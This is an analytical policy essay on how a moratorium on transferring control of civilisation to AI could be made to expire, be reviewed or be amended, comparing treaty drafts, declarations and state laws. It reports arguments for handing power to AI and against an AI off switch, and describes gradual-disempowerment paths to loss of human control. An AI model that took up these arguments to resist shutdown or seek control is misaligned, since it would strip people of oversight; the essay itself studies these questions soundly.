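# Sunset Clauses and Amendment Rules for a Moratorium on AI Succession

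## What would a moratorium on AI succession forbid, and why must it be open to change?

AI succession is the transfer of final control over civilisation's future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive it. A moratorium on AI succession would forbid that transfer until a set date, until a condition is met, or until a later decision ends the ban. People who disagree about whether AI systems should ever take over can still support it if they agree that nobody yet knows enough to let them.

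A moratorium on AI succession ought to be hard to lift, because nobody can undo a succession that turns out badly. But the people who write it will know very little about the systems they are excluding, so people who learn more ought to be able to lift it. Legislators and constitutional designers have long handled milder versions of this conflict with expiry dates, compulsory reviews, voting thresholds, and clauses that put a rule beyond ordinary change. How well those devices would work here depends on what the ban covers and how it could fail.

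### What counts as succession

Writers on the subject use "handoff", "handover" and "succession" more or less interchangeably, and they conflate several things that a legal text would have to distinguish.

AI succession can mean that humans go extinct and AI replaces them, or that humans survive but AI directs their civilisation. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be extinction without succession. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026), a critical account of opinion in San Francisco, distinguishes the few people who would welcome human extinction from a larger group who want humanity to live on in comfort but would entrust its direction to an AI. A ban that only forbade killing people would therefore miss the version with more supporters.

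Posthumans, meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds, are a harder case. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that talk of AI successors hides the related ambition of many technologists, who reject rule by separate AIs but want posthumans to supplant the biological species. Drafters would have to say whether an uploaded person counts as a human or as an AI system, and a careless answer could let people evade the whole ban.

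Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also differs from succession because it creates a capability rather than transferring authority. In principle, a society could build superintelligence and refuse succession indefinitely, but many people doubt that the refusal would last. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that, once superintelligence exists, they could see no option other than the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one plan that avoids handover without being at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI. If they are right, a ban on succession that leaves superintelligence legal is weak, which is one reason to ban building it too. The two bans still need separate rules for ending, because people might reasonably allow superintelligence to be built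 decades before they allow it to govern.

Finally, a moratorium would still allow AI advisers, because a president who consults an AI and remains free to ignore it has not handed over any power. It would preserve the human veto, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants to keep only temporarily. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* supports a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI, but argues that this period should end because a human veto over a wiser machine would be like an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

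### Who wants succession, and on what conditions

Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, makes two independent claims. The first is that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. The second is that these AIs should be philosophically reflective, changing their values in response to moral argument rather than preserving something close to the values of the 21st century.

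The first claim rests on the potential advantages of AIs in virtue, intelligence and speed. Designers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, whereas humans evolved without such design, so there is less of a limit on how scrupulous or compassionate an AI could be. Superintelligent AIs would also judge factual matters better, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition. During very rapid technological change, some decisions may also be needed faster than any human can make them.

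The second claim rests on an estimate of how much is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. An optimal world follows the right values, a compromise world follows a fair bargain among reasonable moral theories, and in an unguided world, as now, nobody optimises for anything moral in particular. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. Human rule probably leads to the unguided world. So on this view, if there is a correct morality to find, permanent human rule forfeits more than 99 per cent of what the future could be worth.

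Part of the reason is that moral theories disagree sharply about large populations. Under totalism, the value of a population is its total welfare. Under critical-level theories, an extra happy life adds value only if its welfare passes some threshold. The best world according to totalism might contain vast numbers of barely happy people, and a critical-level theorist could call that world actively bad. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans will settle such questions, and doubts even more that they would act on an answer they disliked. The essay's recurring example is wild animals, who are almost all of the sentient beings alive now and are ignored in most decisions. Digital minds, if they can exist, could be far more numerous, and humans might neglect them in the same way.

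Even so, Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over today. The essay sets six preconditions:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden scheming motives, either from consistently friendly behaviour when they had real chances to misbehave or from research that reads their motives directly.
- Philosophical aptitude: a genuine interest in moral truth, including some moral views that people do not hold. Surveys of professional philosophers and purpose-built benchmarks could test for it.
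- No lock-in: a willingness to go on revising their values as evidence comes in.
- Coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current AIs lack.
- Intelligence equal to the decisions in question, with "immense cognitive superiority" before humans turn over most of them.
- Testing: a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then a critical period of joint decision-making.

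These read like a first draft of the conditions for lifting a moratorium, and such conditions would be hard to apply. The first two can conflict, because an aligned AI behaves as people hope, while a philosophically gifted one sometimes reaches moral conclusions that people reject. If an AI expresses a shocking moral opinion, an inspector has to decide whether it has discovered something or malfunctioned. Surveying philosophers helps only a little, since, as the essay points out, even those who spend their lives on these questions have not agreed on the answers.

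Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls for a "worthy successor" to humanity. The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, an episode of Faggella's interview series, introduces the subject as the posthuman intelligences "that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it now but may not be its best carrier. Faggella's argument does not guarantee humans the deal that Bentham's Bulldog would offer them, in which they keep the solar system and the AIs direct the rest.

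Others set different conditions. The cosmologist Martin Rees would have humanity step aside if the AIs are conscious, judging by the title of The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. Teslo reports that the essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, seems to want hardly any condition. In a newspaper essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he likens AIs to children and asks what parent would want a button to turn a child off. Anyone drafting a moratorium meant to end "when the AIs are ready" would have to choose among consciousness, alignment and wisdom, because an AI could have any one of them without the others.

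The number of people who hold such views is unclear. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected handover in late November 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know handover is unwanted and have no better plan.

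Some of the critics' objections are more basic than others. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would have given its consent. Better tests and a fair vote would partly answer both questions. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, makes the more basic objection that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which a successor could count as better. The essay *why i am not a successionist* defends preferring a future of actual human descendants, even if it contains less total value, because descent matters. It contrasts humans evolving from chimpanzees with a case in which chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became wise and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will drift beyond recognition over long periods anyway. That weakens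 the case for attachment to present values, but does little to weaken the case for attachment to lineage.

People with that attachment would not accept any evidence about the AIs as a reason to lift the ban, and they would not see permanent human rule as a failure. The case for a *provisional* ban therefore has to rest on people who think evidence could matter. They also have some reason to distrust their own enthusiasm for AI succession. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of successionist ideas to the discomfort of thinking about AI risk, which people can relieve by recasting their replacement as heroic or inevitable. Explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it, but this explanation suggests that a decade of rapid AI progress is a bad time to act on it.

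### Waiting, and why it is not neutral

The best-known proposal for waiting is the long reflection, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularised. It holds that once humanity is safe from immediate catastrophe, it should take the time it needs to settle questions of value before it takes irreversible steps. They have in mind questions like the dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists, since whoever fills the galaxies according to the wrong theory may be unable to correct the mistake.

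The argument for delaying succession is that no one knows how good the AI successors would be, and society could not reverse the transfer of power unless the AIs agreed. A society that waits can still hand over power next century.

Bentham's Bulldog, whose essay is about whether to hand control to AI and only incidentally about when, accepts much of this but argues that continued human rule is also risky. Someone could equally call human rule an irreversible decision and demand certainty before continuing it. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. And an early handoff could include a legal process for humans to retake control, something like a constitutional convention.

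The suggestion of a legal way back is the weakest part of the reply. A right to take power back from a vastly more capable party works only if that party is willing to honour it, and doubts about the AIs' motives were the reason for waiting. The asymmetry is therefore real, but the point about human lock-in still holds, and a moratorium strengthens it in two ways.

Humans stay in charge during a moratorium. They decide whether to create digital minds, how to treat them, whether to let them vote, and who owns what in space. Some of those decisions may be as hard to reverse as succession itself.

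Humans also decide when the moratorium ends, so they are judging their own case. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have already made the moral changes they minded least, so the errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be the ones they least want corrected. On this argument, the better the AI's moral judgement, the less its advice will please the people deciding whether to trust it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore worries that even short-term measures against handoff lower the odds that it ever happens, but also considers permanent human rule probably infeasible "absent a very high level of top-down coordination". An effective worldwide moratorium would itself be such coordination, and the inspectors and treaties that made it work could also make it permanent.

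A toy calculation illustrates both dangers. Suppose continued human rule has a value of 0, succession has a value of +100 with good successors and −100 with bad ones, and the chance of good ones is 60 per cent. Handing over immediately then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If people instead wait until they can tell good successors from bad, and hand over only to good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60, ignoring any losses from delay. The extra 40 is option value, the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more.

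That figure assumes that the ban ends if the successors are good and stays in place if they are bad. Let *q* be the chance that it ends in the first case, and *r* the chance that it ends in the second. Waiting is then worth 60*q* − 40*r*. A ban that lapses regardless of what anyone has learned (*q* and *r* both 1) is worth 20, the same as no ban, while a ban that nobody can ever lift (both 0) is worth 0, which on these numbers is worse than no ban.

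In hasty succession, the ban ends before anyone has good grounds to trust the successors, and *r* measures this risk. In the permanent human-favouring default, human rule continues forever because nobody can lift the ban, whatever they learn, and this risk grows as *q* falls. Which failure is more worrying depends on the payoffs. If the loss from bad successors were 1,000 instead of 100, the formula would become 60*q* − 400*r*, and a 15 per cent chance of ending the ban in error would cancel the whole benefit of a perfect *q*. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts human rule at under 1 per cent of the best outcome, would worry much more about *q* than most people do. Designers face a trade-off because the obvious ways of lowering *r* tend to lower *q* as well.

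Lawmakers can set that balance with four main devices from constitutional practice. A sunset clause ends the ban on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires a designated body to re-examine the ban at set times, but does not end it. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of votes, to lift or renew the ban. Entrenchment makes the ban harder to change than ordinary law, and its most extreme form, an eternity clause, forbids any amendment.

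### What would trigger the ban if control passes gradually?

All four devices govern a decision about the ban. They are no help if control passes without anyone taking one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how that could happen. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI replaces human labour, that dependence disappears, much as oil revenue frees some governments from needing their citizens' taxes. This can happen without any AI plotting it, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival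 states. The companies that gain can spend their money on changing the rules and public opinion.

In government the result could look quite normal. Elections continue and politicians sign the laws, but they turn to AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to draft it, and even what the existing law is. Humans remain sovereign in name. No one has transferred final control, and each step (a drafting tool, an automated procurement office) was a lawful use of an adviser. Hasty succession could happen this way while a moratorium stayed in force, word for word, with no vote to lift it.

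*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event, and concludes that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and to meet people's material needs. These are tasks for ordinary regulation, and a prohibition cannot do them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual loss of control, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A halt on building more capable systems would break that assumption, but a ban on succession alone would not.

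Bentham's Bulldog thinks the trigger problem is smaller than it looks, because a handoff would eventually require giving AIs control of the legal system, and somebody would have to do that by a specific act. On this view, AIs might come to do much of the world's work and take part in its culture before any handoff occurred. The argument has some merit. Granting AIs political rights happens on a identifiable date, and so does passing a statute that lets an AI issue final judgments or command troops with no human able to overrule it. Drafters could list such acts and forbid them, and a court could tell whether one had occurred.

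The same essay, though, compares a good handoff to the way each generation inherits power from the last, which happens without anyone choosing it. If the comparison holds, the legal acts may only record a change that has already happened. By then, a legislature that depended on AI systems to run the country might find it very hard to withhold formal power from them.

So a list of forbidden acts would cover open transfers but miss slow ones. A general standard, such as a requirement that humans keep the effective ability to overrule any AI decision of public importance, would cover slow transfers too, but someone would have to judge when that ability had been lost. Enforcing the standard well would require estimates of how far disempowerment has progressed, and Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to make them. They also warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend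 on more AI, in which case the officials responsible for the standard would rely on AI systems to judge whether humans were still in charge.

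## What do current proposals to halt advanced AI say about their own end?

The best-known proposals to halt advanced AI would forbid people to build superintelligence, and most of them never mention succession. The most complete is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article I* forbids member states to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A parliament could therefore hand its powers to a weaker AI without breaching the treaty.

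The treaty's rules on who may lift the ban and how often it must be reviewed would also suit a moratorium on succession, because such rules work in much the same way whatever a ban forbids. Its tests for lifting the ban would be poorly suited, because proof that people can build superintelligence and keep control of it would be a reason to let them build it, but not to give up that control. An AI could pass such a test and still lack the moral judgement that Bentham's Bulldog would demand of a successor. A ban on building superintelligence also prevents people from gathering some of the evidence they would need to decide on succession, because they can't examine the judgement of a system they aren't allowed to build.

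### Bans that end on a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. It includes no end date or review, and does not specify who would decide whether the conditions are met.

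The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary for ending the ban but not sufficient. If scientists agreed and the public approved, governments could keep the ban anyway without contradicting the Statement.

The signatories seem to disagree about how long the prohibition would last. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes some of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists can never honestly reach the required consensus, and the ban is permanent. The loose wording probably helped attract such a wide range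 of people, but their disagreement will surface when somebody declares the conditions met.

The second condition may also depend on the first. In a poll the institute released with the Statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Those respondents would presumably give their buy-in once scientists agreed, so scientists would in effect decide whether both conditions were met.

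MIRI's later version of its treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has more detailed conditions. It suggests that before lifting the ban, governments might wait for a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to proceed with due caution. They might also want progress on unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues accept that meeting these conditions could take decades. But they offer the list as a subject for debate, and their articles on revision and duration do not refer to it, so the governments in charge could lift the ban without meeting any of the conditions or keep it after meeting them all.

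### Bans that end by a vote

*Article XIV* of the treaty on the book's website lets any member state propose an amendment, which the head of the treaty's new agency circulates to the others. At least a third of the members must support considering it, and it takes effect only when all members have accepted it, with no negative votes. Proposals that the agency's Executive Council recommends to every member have a quicker route. They pass automatically if no member rejects them within 90 days, so supporters need not collect acceptances, but a single member can still block them.

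If the proposed treaty had 191 members, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does, 64 states would have to agree even to consider ending the ban, and any one member could then keep it in force. Members must also hold a review conference every three years to examine whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. Article XIV gives the conference no power to change anything, so the ban continues if delegates cannot agree.

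Lifting the ban outright would require an amendment, since it would change the treaty's purpose, but loosening it might not. Under Article III, the agency's technical staff may propose new definitions and thresholds. If the Executive Council cannot reach consensus on them within a day, it can accept them by a simple majority of members present and voting. The council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten members make a quorum. As few as six states could therefore raise the draft's limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations on training runs, the computations that produce AI models. If they raised it far enough, the treaty would still ban superintelligence but would have little means of enforcing the ban. A member could complain that this effectively changed the treaty's purpose, but under Article XI it would take the complaint to the same Executive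 Council.

Oddly, exempting a particular activity, such as medical AI, from the limit takes two thirds of the council, while raising the limit for everybody takes only a simple majority. Article III also contains a small sunset clause. In an emergency, the agency's head can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The version by Scher and colleagues is far easier to amend. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, which may remain the only two, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The council can amend any article by consensus. It must consider other member states' recommendations but need not adopt them, and it must invite those states to a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council is more flexible and that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term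 pressure to relax it. They write in their commentary that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the two governments' agreement. Those two could end the ban for every member, whereas the website version lets any one of perhaps 190 states block its end.

Both versions last indefinitely, and both let a member leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause, with 90 days' notice. During its last year, the departing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment to approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Afterwards the remaining members may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these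 measures go beyond the precedents they could readily find. Withdrawing would not free a country from the ban, even if it had concluded that the ban was no longer needed.

The people behind the treaty do not want it to last forever. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways of creating AI, or that some rogue actor will get round the ban. They guess that keeping the ban forever would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. Even without such control, they would consider a permanent ban a poor choice, because they think humanity's descendants deserve to become whatever they wish to be. The best plan they can think of is to buy enough time for biotechnology to make human researchers much more intelligent, so that those researchers have a chance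 of getting superintelligence right at the first attempt. The treaty's articles do not commit members to that research, and the arrival of more intelligent researchers would not trigger a vote.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Both versions of the treaty leave training runs below 10²² operations unmonitored, which is a hundredth of the banned size. At that rate of progress, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began could be trained with less than 10²² in a little over four years. The drafts restrict research into better training methods to slow this progress, and the agency could lower the thresholds. If both measures failed, the ban would stop working without any amendment, review or vote.

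### Bans that end by the clock

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Conscious machines could suffer, and they could one day far outnumber humans. Without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the risk, and Metzinger thinks it unethical to take incalculable risks of that size.

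Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 comes with an obligation to fund research on artificial suffering. The findings could lead to repeal before 2050, a continued ban after it, or finer rules about which kinds of conscious experience, if any, people may create. This is sensible because it makes people learn something before the deadline. But Metzinger does not specify who would decide, or what would happen in 2050 if nobody did, though on a plain reading the ban would lapse.

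Metzinger also fears that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering could be the first to produce it. A moratorium on succession may face the same problem, because people would learn whether to trust possible successors partly by building and testing them, and could lose control to them in the process. Metzinger's ban would mainly obstruct people who want conscious successors, such as Daniel Faggella. It would not itself prevent succession, since an AI could take control without being conscious.

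MacAskill, who helped to popularise the long reflection, has proposed a much shorter pause. Under *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026), the United States would promise to halt frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed a threshold marking the start of very rapid progress. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would judge when that had happened. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would spend the month drafting treaties on AI development, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. The delegates could extend the month if they needed more time.

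Experts decide when the pause begins, and it ends after 30 days unless governments renew it. It is deliberately short because a leading country could stop for a month without losing its lead. Without renewal, development may resume on day 31 even if the treaties are unfinished. Any lasting protection against succession would have to come from what the delegates had written by the time the pause ended.

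### Rules with no end point

Some other texts declare that humans must stay in charge. They come closer to forbidding succession itself than the bans on superintelligence do, and they contain no provisions for ending.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people and 313 organisations, criticises in its preamble an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. Its ban on superintelligence is provisional, because it repeats the Statement's two conditions and would let developers build superintelligence if scientists and the public were satisfied. It attaches no condition to its principle that human control is "non-negotiable", or to its rule against legal personhood for AI, which makes both in effect permanent. Even if superintelligence were allowed, humans would always have to keep the authority and capacity to override it.

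Two more of its clauses affect whether anyone could reconsider. One forbids AI development that severely limits humanity's future options or irreversibly limits its agency. This clause restricts only AI development, so it protects the option of continued human rule but does not keep succession available as a later choice. The other is that developers should not design AI systems that deserve personhood. If they comply, people will never meet the kind of AI that might give them a reason to change their minds.

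The Declaration's website also reports a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, of whom 80 per cent chose to keep humans in charge with strong oversight. The alternative was fast, lightly regulated AI, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters want human control to be permanent.

Several American states have put part of this programme into law. Idaho denied AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and by June bills were pending in five more states. None of these laws and bills includes a sunset clause or a scientific review. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, weather, plants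 or bodies of water. Such a law blocks one of the open, datable acts by which a state might begin a handover, but it would not stop officials from following an AI's advice on everything.

A legislature could undo these laws more easily than the members of MIRI's first treaty could undo that treaty. Utah's law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it by the usual majority, even though it lists the legislature among the bodies it restrains. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay, worries about the effects such laws could have before they are repealed. In 1996 the US Congress barred a federal health agency from using its money to campaign for gun control. Researchers could still legally study gun violence, but their funding fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years because institutions inferred that they should avoid the subject. Rost concedes that the AI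 laws work differently, because they do not affect research funding.

The essay offers two repairs that would leave the prohibitions in force today. They could expire after ten years unless legislators reauthorised them, or legislators could be required to review them if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science of AI cognition had materially changed. Some sponsors would see no need for either. A scientific assessment is unlikely to change the view of the sponsor of Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient. Rost reports that the sponsor, when asked how anyone could be sure, appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image.

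On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check the developers, and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI is a force for good. None of the four would prohibit superintelligence, and Burnham announced no date for revisiting the principle. Governments have yet to agree the Compact, so they could still add a review clause. If they copied "always" into a binding text without one, they would commit to permanent human control without having debated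 whether it should be permanent.

### Which failure each text leaves open

| Text | What it restricts | When it ends | Required review | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Statement | Building superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | None | Nobody named |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treaty | Building superintelligence | Never, unless amended | Every three years | All members; a council majority for thresholds |
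| Scher and colleagues, agreement | Building superintelligence | Never, unless amended | Every three years | The council by consensus, at first the US and China |
| Metzinger | Research that risks conscious AI | 2050, or earlier or later | Continuing research | Nobody named |
| MacAskill | Frontier AI development | After one month, unless extended | A convention during the pause | The convention |
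| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Loss of human control; AI personhood; superintelligence | Never for the first two; the Statement's conditions for the third | None | Nobody named |
| Utah Legislature, HB 249 | Legal personhood for AI | Never, unless repealed | None | The legislature, by ordinary majority |
| Prime Minister's Office, proposed principle | Loss of human control | Never ("always") | None | Governments, if they adopt it |

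MacAskill's pause is the most exposed to hasty succession, since it ends on schedule whether or not the delegates have learned anything. Metzinger's ban has the same weakness, since it expires in 2050 if nobody acts. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is exposed because two governments that both wanted to resume could end it together without meeting any binding condition. The governments' distrust of each other gives some protection, though probably less than a test they had to pass before resuming.

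The Declaration's control principle and Burnham's "always" are more likely to fail by creating a permanent default that favours humans. The state laws also tend toward such a default, but less strongly, because an ordinary majority can repeal them.

Two texts are open to both failures. The Statement names nobody to judge whether its conditions are met, so a government that wants to build could announce a scientific consensus, and a government opposed to building could deny that one exists indefinitely. Under the treaty on the book's website, one state can block changes to the ban's wording forever, while six states on the council can raise its thresholds until it restricts very little.

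All the bans on superintelligence also leave hasty succession open by the gradual route, through dependence on weaker AI systems that they permit.

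## What does an expiry date protect against, and what does it risk?

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win the votes to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents win the votes to repeal it. The text of the ban can be the same in both cases, so the clause changes only what happens if the legislature does nothing.

Legislatures often do nothing, which puts whoever needs a new law at a disadvantage. A bill in the US Congress normally has to get through committees, both houses and the president's office, and a fairly small group can stop it along the way. If a moratorium on AI succession has a sunset clause, its supporters need a new law to extend it. This makes a permanent human-favouring default less likely and hasty succession more likely.

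### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, starts from the premise that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property without owning it or running it down. Jefferson reasoned that the dead have no rights over the earth, so a generation can bind itself but not the next one.

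To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagines one whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die 34 years later. At 21 they may take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then sets the limit at the point when most of the adults who agreed to a debt have died. He calculates this from the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. A society with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths would have 348,417 members over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years. His letter is mainly about public debt, but he applies the same limit to constitutions and laws.

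Jefferson argued that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". To the objection that later generations can repeal what they dislike, he answered that repeal would be just as good if majorities could always get their way fairly and without obstruction, but factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal.

This principle counts against a perpetual ban on succession, and even more against succession itself, which would bind every later generation with no date to reconsider. The number 19 came from eighteenth-century death rates. It measures how quickly a population replaces its voters, which has little to do with how quickly voters learn about AI, so it is no guide to how long a moratorium should last.

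In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison admires Jefferson's idea but doubts that it would work. He argues that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that it might expire before people agreed on a new one, leaving them with no lawful government. Some obligations, such as debts for repelling a conquest, ought to pass to the next generation, which the conquest would also have harmed. Most property rights would expire along with ordinary laws unless legislators always renewed those laws in time. Madison predicts violent struggles between people who want to revive the old rights and people who want to redraw them, and thinks property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

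Jefferson argued that the power of repeal is a poor protection against oppression because of the obstacles to passing laws. Madison also points out that the same obstacles make the power of renewal an equally poor protection against anarchy. Both men were right, because these obstacles favor whichever outcome is the default. Lawmakers choosing a default should therefore ask which outcome would do more harm if it came about through inaction.

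Madison's solution was tacit assent, the assumption that people accept a law if they do not object to it. This is reasonable for most laws, but applied to a moratorium on AI succession, it could let human rule become permanent without anyone choosing it.

### The case for temporary laws, and the case against

Madison did not oppose temporary laws in general. According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), he successfully proposed an expiry date for the Impost Act, a law on import duties, in the First Congress. Gersen, a legal scholar, thinks temporary laws should be the norm in some fields, mostly because of what legislators can learn between votes.

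Legislators who have to decide again in five years will know at least as much then as they do now. If the question has a right answer and isn't just a matter of preference, a second decision improves their chance of getting it right, especially if the first was likely to be wrong. Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks in particular. The public tends to overestimate new and vivid dangers, and politicians find it hard to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them act without making a long commitment while people are frightened.

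Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, reaches a similar view from the history of financial regulation. Congress tends to legislate during a crisis, before anyone understands the causes, and is then slow to correct its mistakes. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one auditing requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Romano recommends sunset provisions with compulsory reviews, along with waivers and small experiments, because knowledge about finance goes out of date so quickly. Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly, and a moratorium might well follow a frightening accident.

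In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for a presumption against temporary laws, since Congress can already amend a law when it learns something new. For example, it banned HIV-positive foreign travellers by statute in 1993 and lifted the ban in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. The fifteen-year gap suggests that repeal can be slow, however. Kysar also denies that people reliably overreact to new risks. They tolerate dangers they already live with and give more weight to immediate losses than to later ones, which may help to explain why lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If Kysar is right, voters would tend to undervalue a ban on succession when it came up for renewal, because the losses it imposed would be immediate and the danger it prevented would still be hypothetical.

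Much of Kysar's evidence comes from the "tax extenders", American tax breaks that Congress renews every year or two. Lobbyists like them because clients must keep paying for help with each renewal, and members of Congress like them because those clients keep donating. When a staffer asked one member why Congress didn't make the extenders permanent, the member answered, "I'd lose all my friends!" Renewals also take up time that legislators could spend on other matters.

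Gersen sees an advantage in these repeated dealings, because legislators can punish a lobbyist who misled them last time. This would be useful with AI companies, which know far more about their systems than any legislature does. But unlike a company seeking a tax break, which needs Congress to act, a company that wants a ban on succession to end only has to stop Congress from renewing it, and could do so without disclosing much. It would also have little reason to fear later punishment if a handover to AI meant that Congress would never vote on another renewal.

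Kysar accepts expiry dates in two situations, crises and experiments, and a moratorium could plausibly count as either. The exception for crises assumes that the emergency will pass, so the law can expire with it and few people will want to renew it. But the reasons for a ban on succession may well grow stronger as AI becomes more capable. Legislators would then have to renew the ban many times, with intense lobbying at each vote.

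### Twenty years, or a quantity of computation

MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He worries that advanced AI could let people make commitments that bind forever, and suggests that every major new law or institution should expire after a set period, such as twenty years, unless lawmakers reauthorise it. The period could also be measured in "subjective" time, with a law expiring after a certain amount of computation. He thinks explicitly temporary commitments are most useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AIs, and he points to Intelsat, a satellite project that began under interim agreements.

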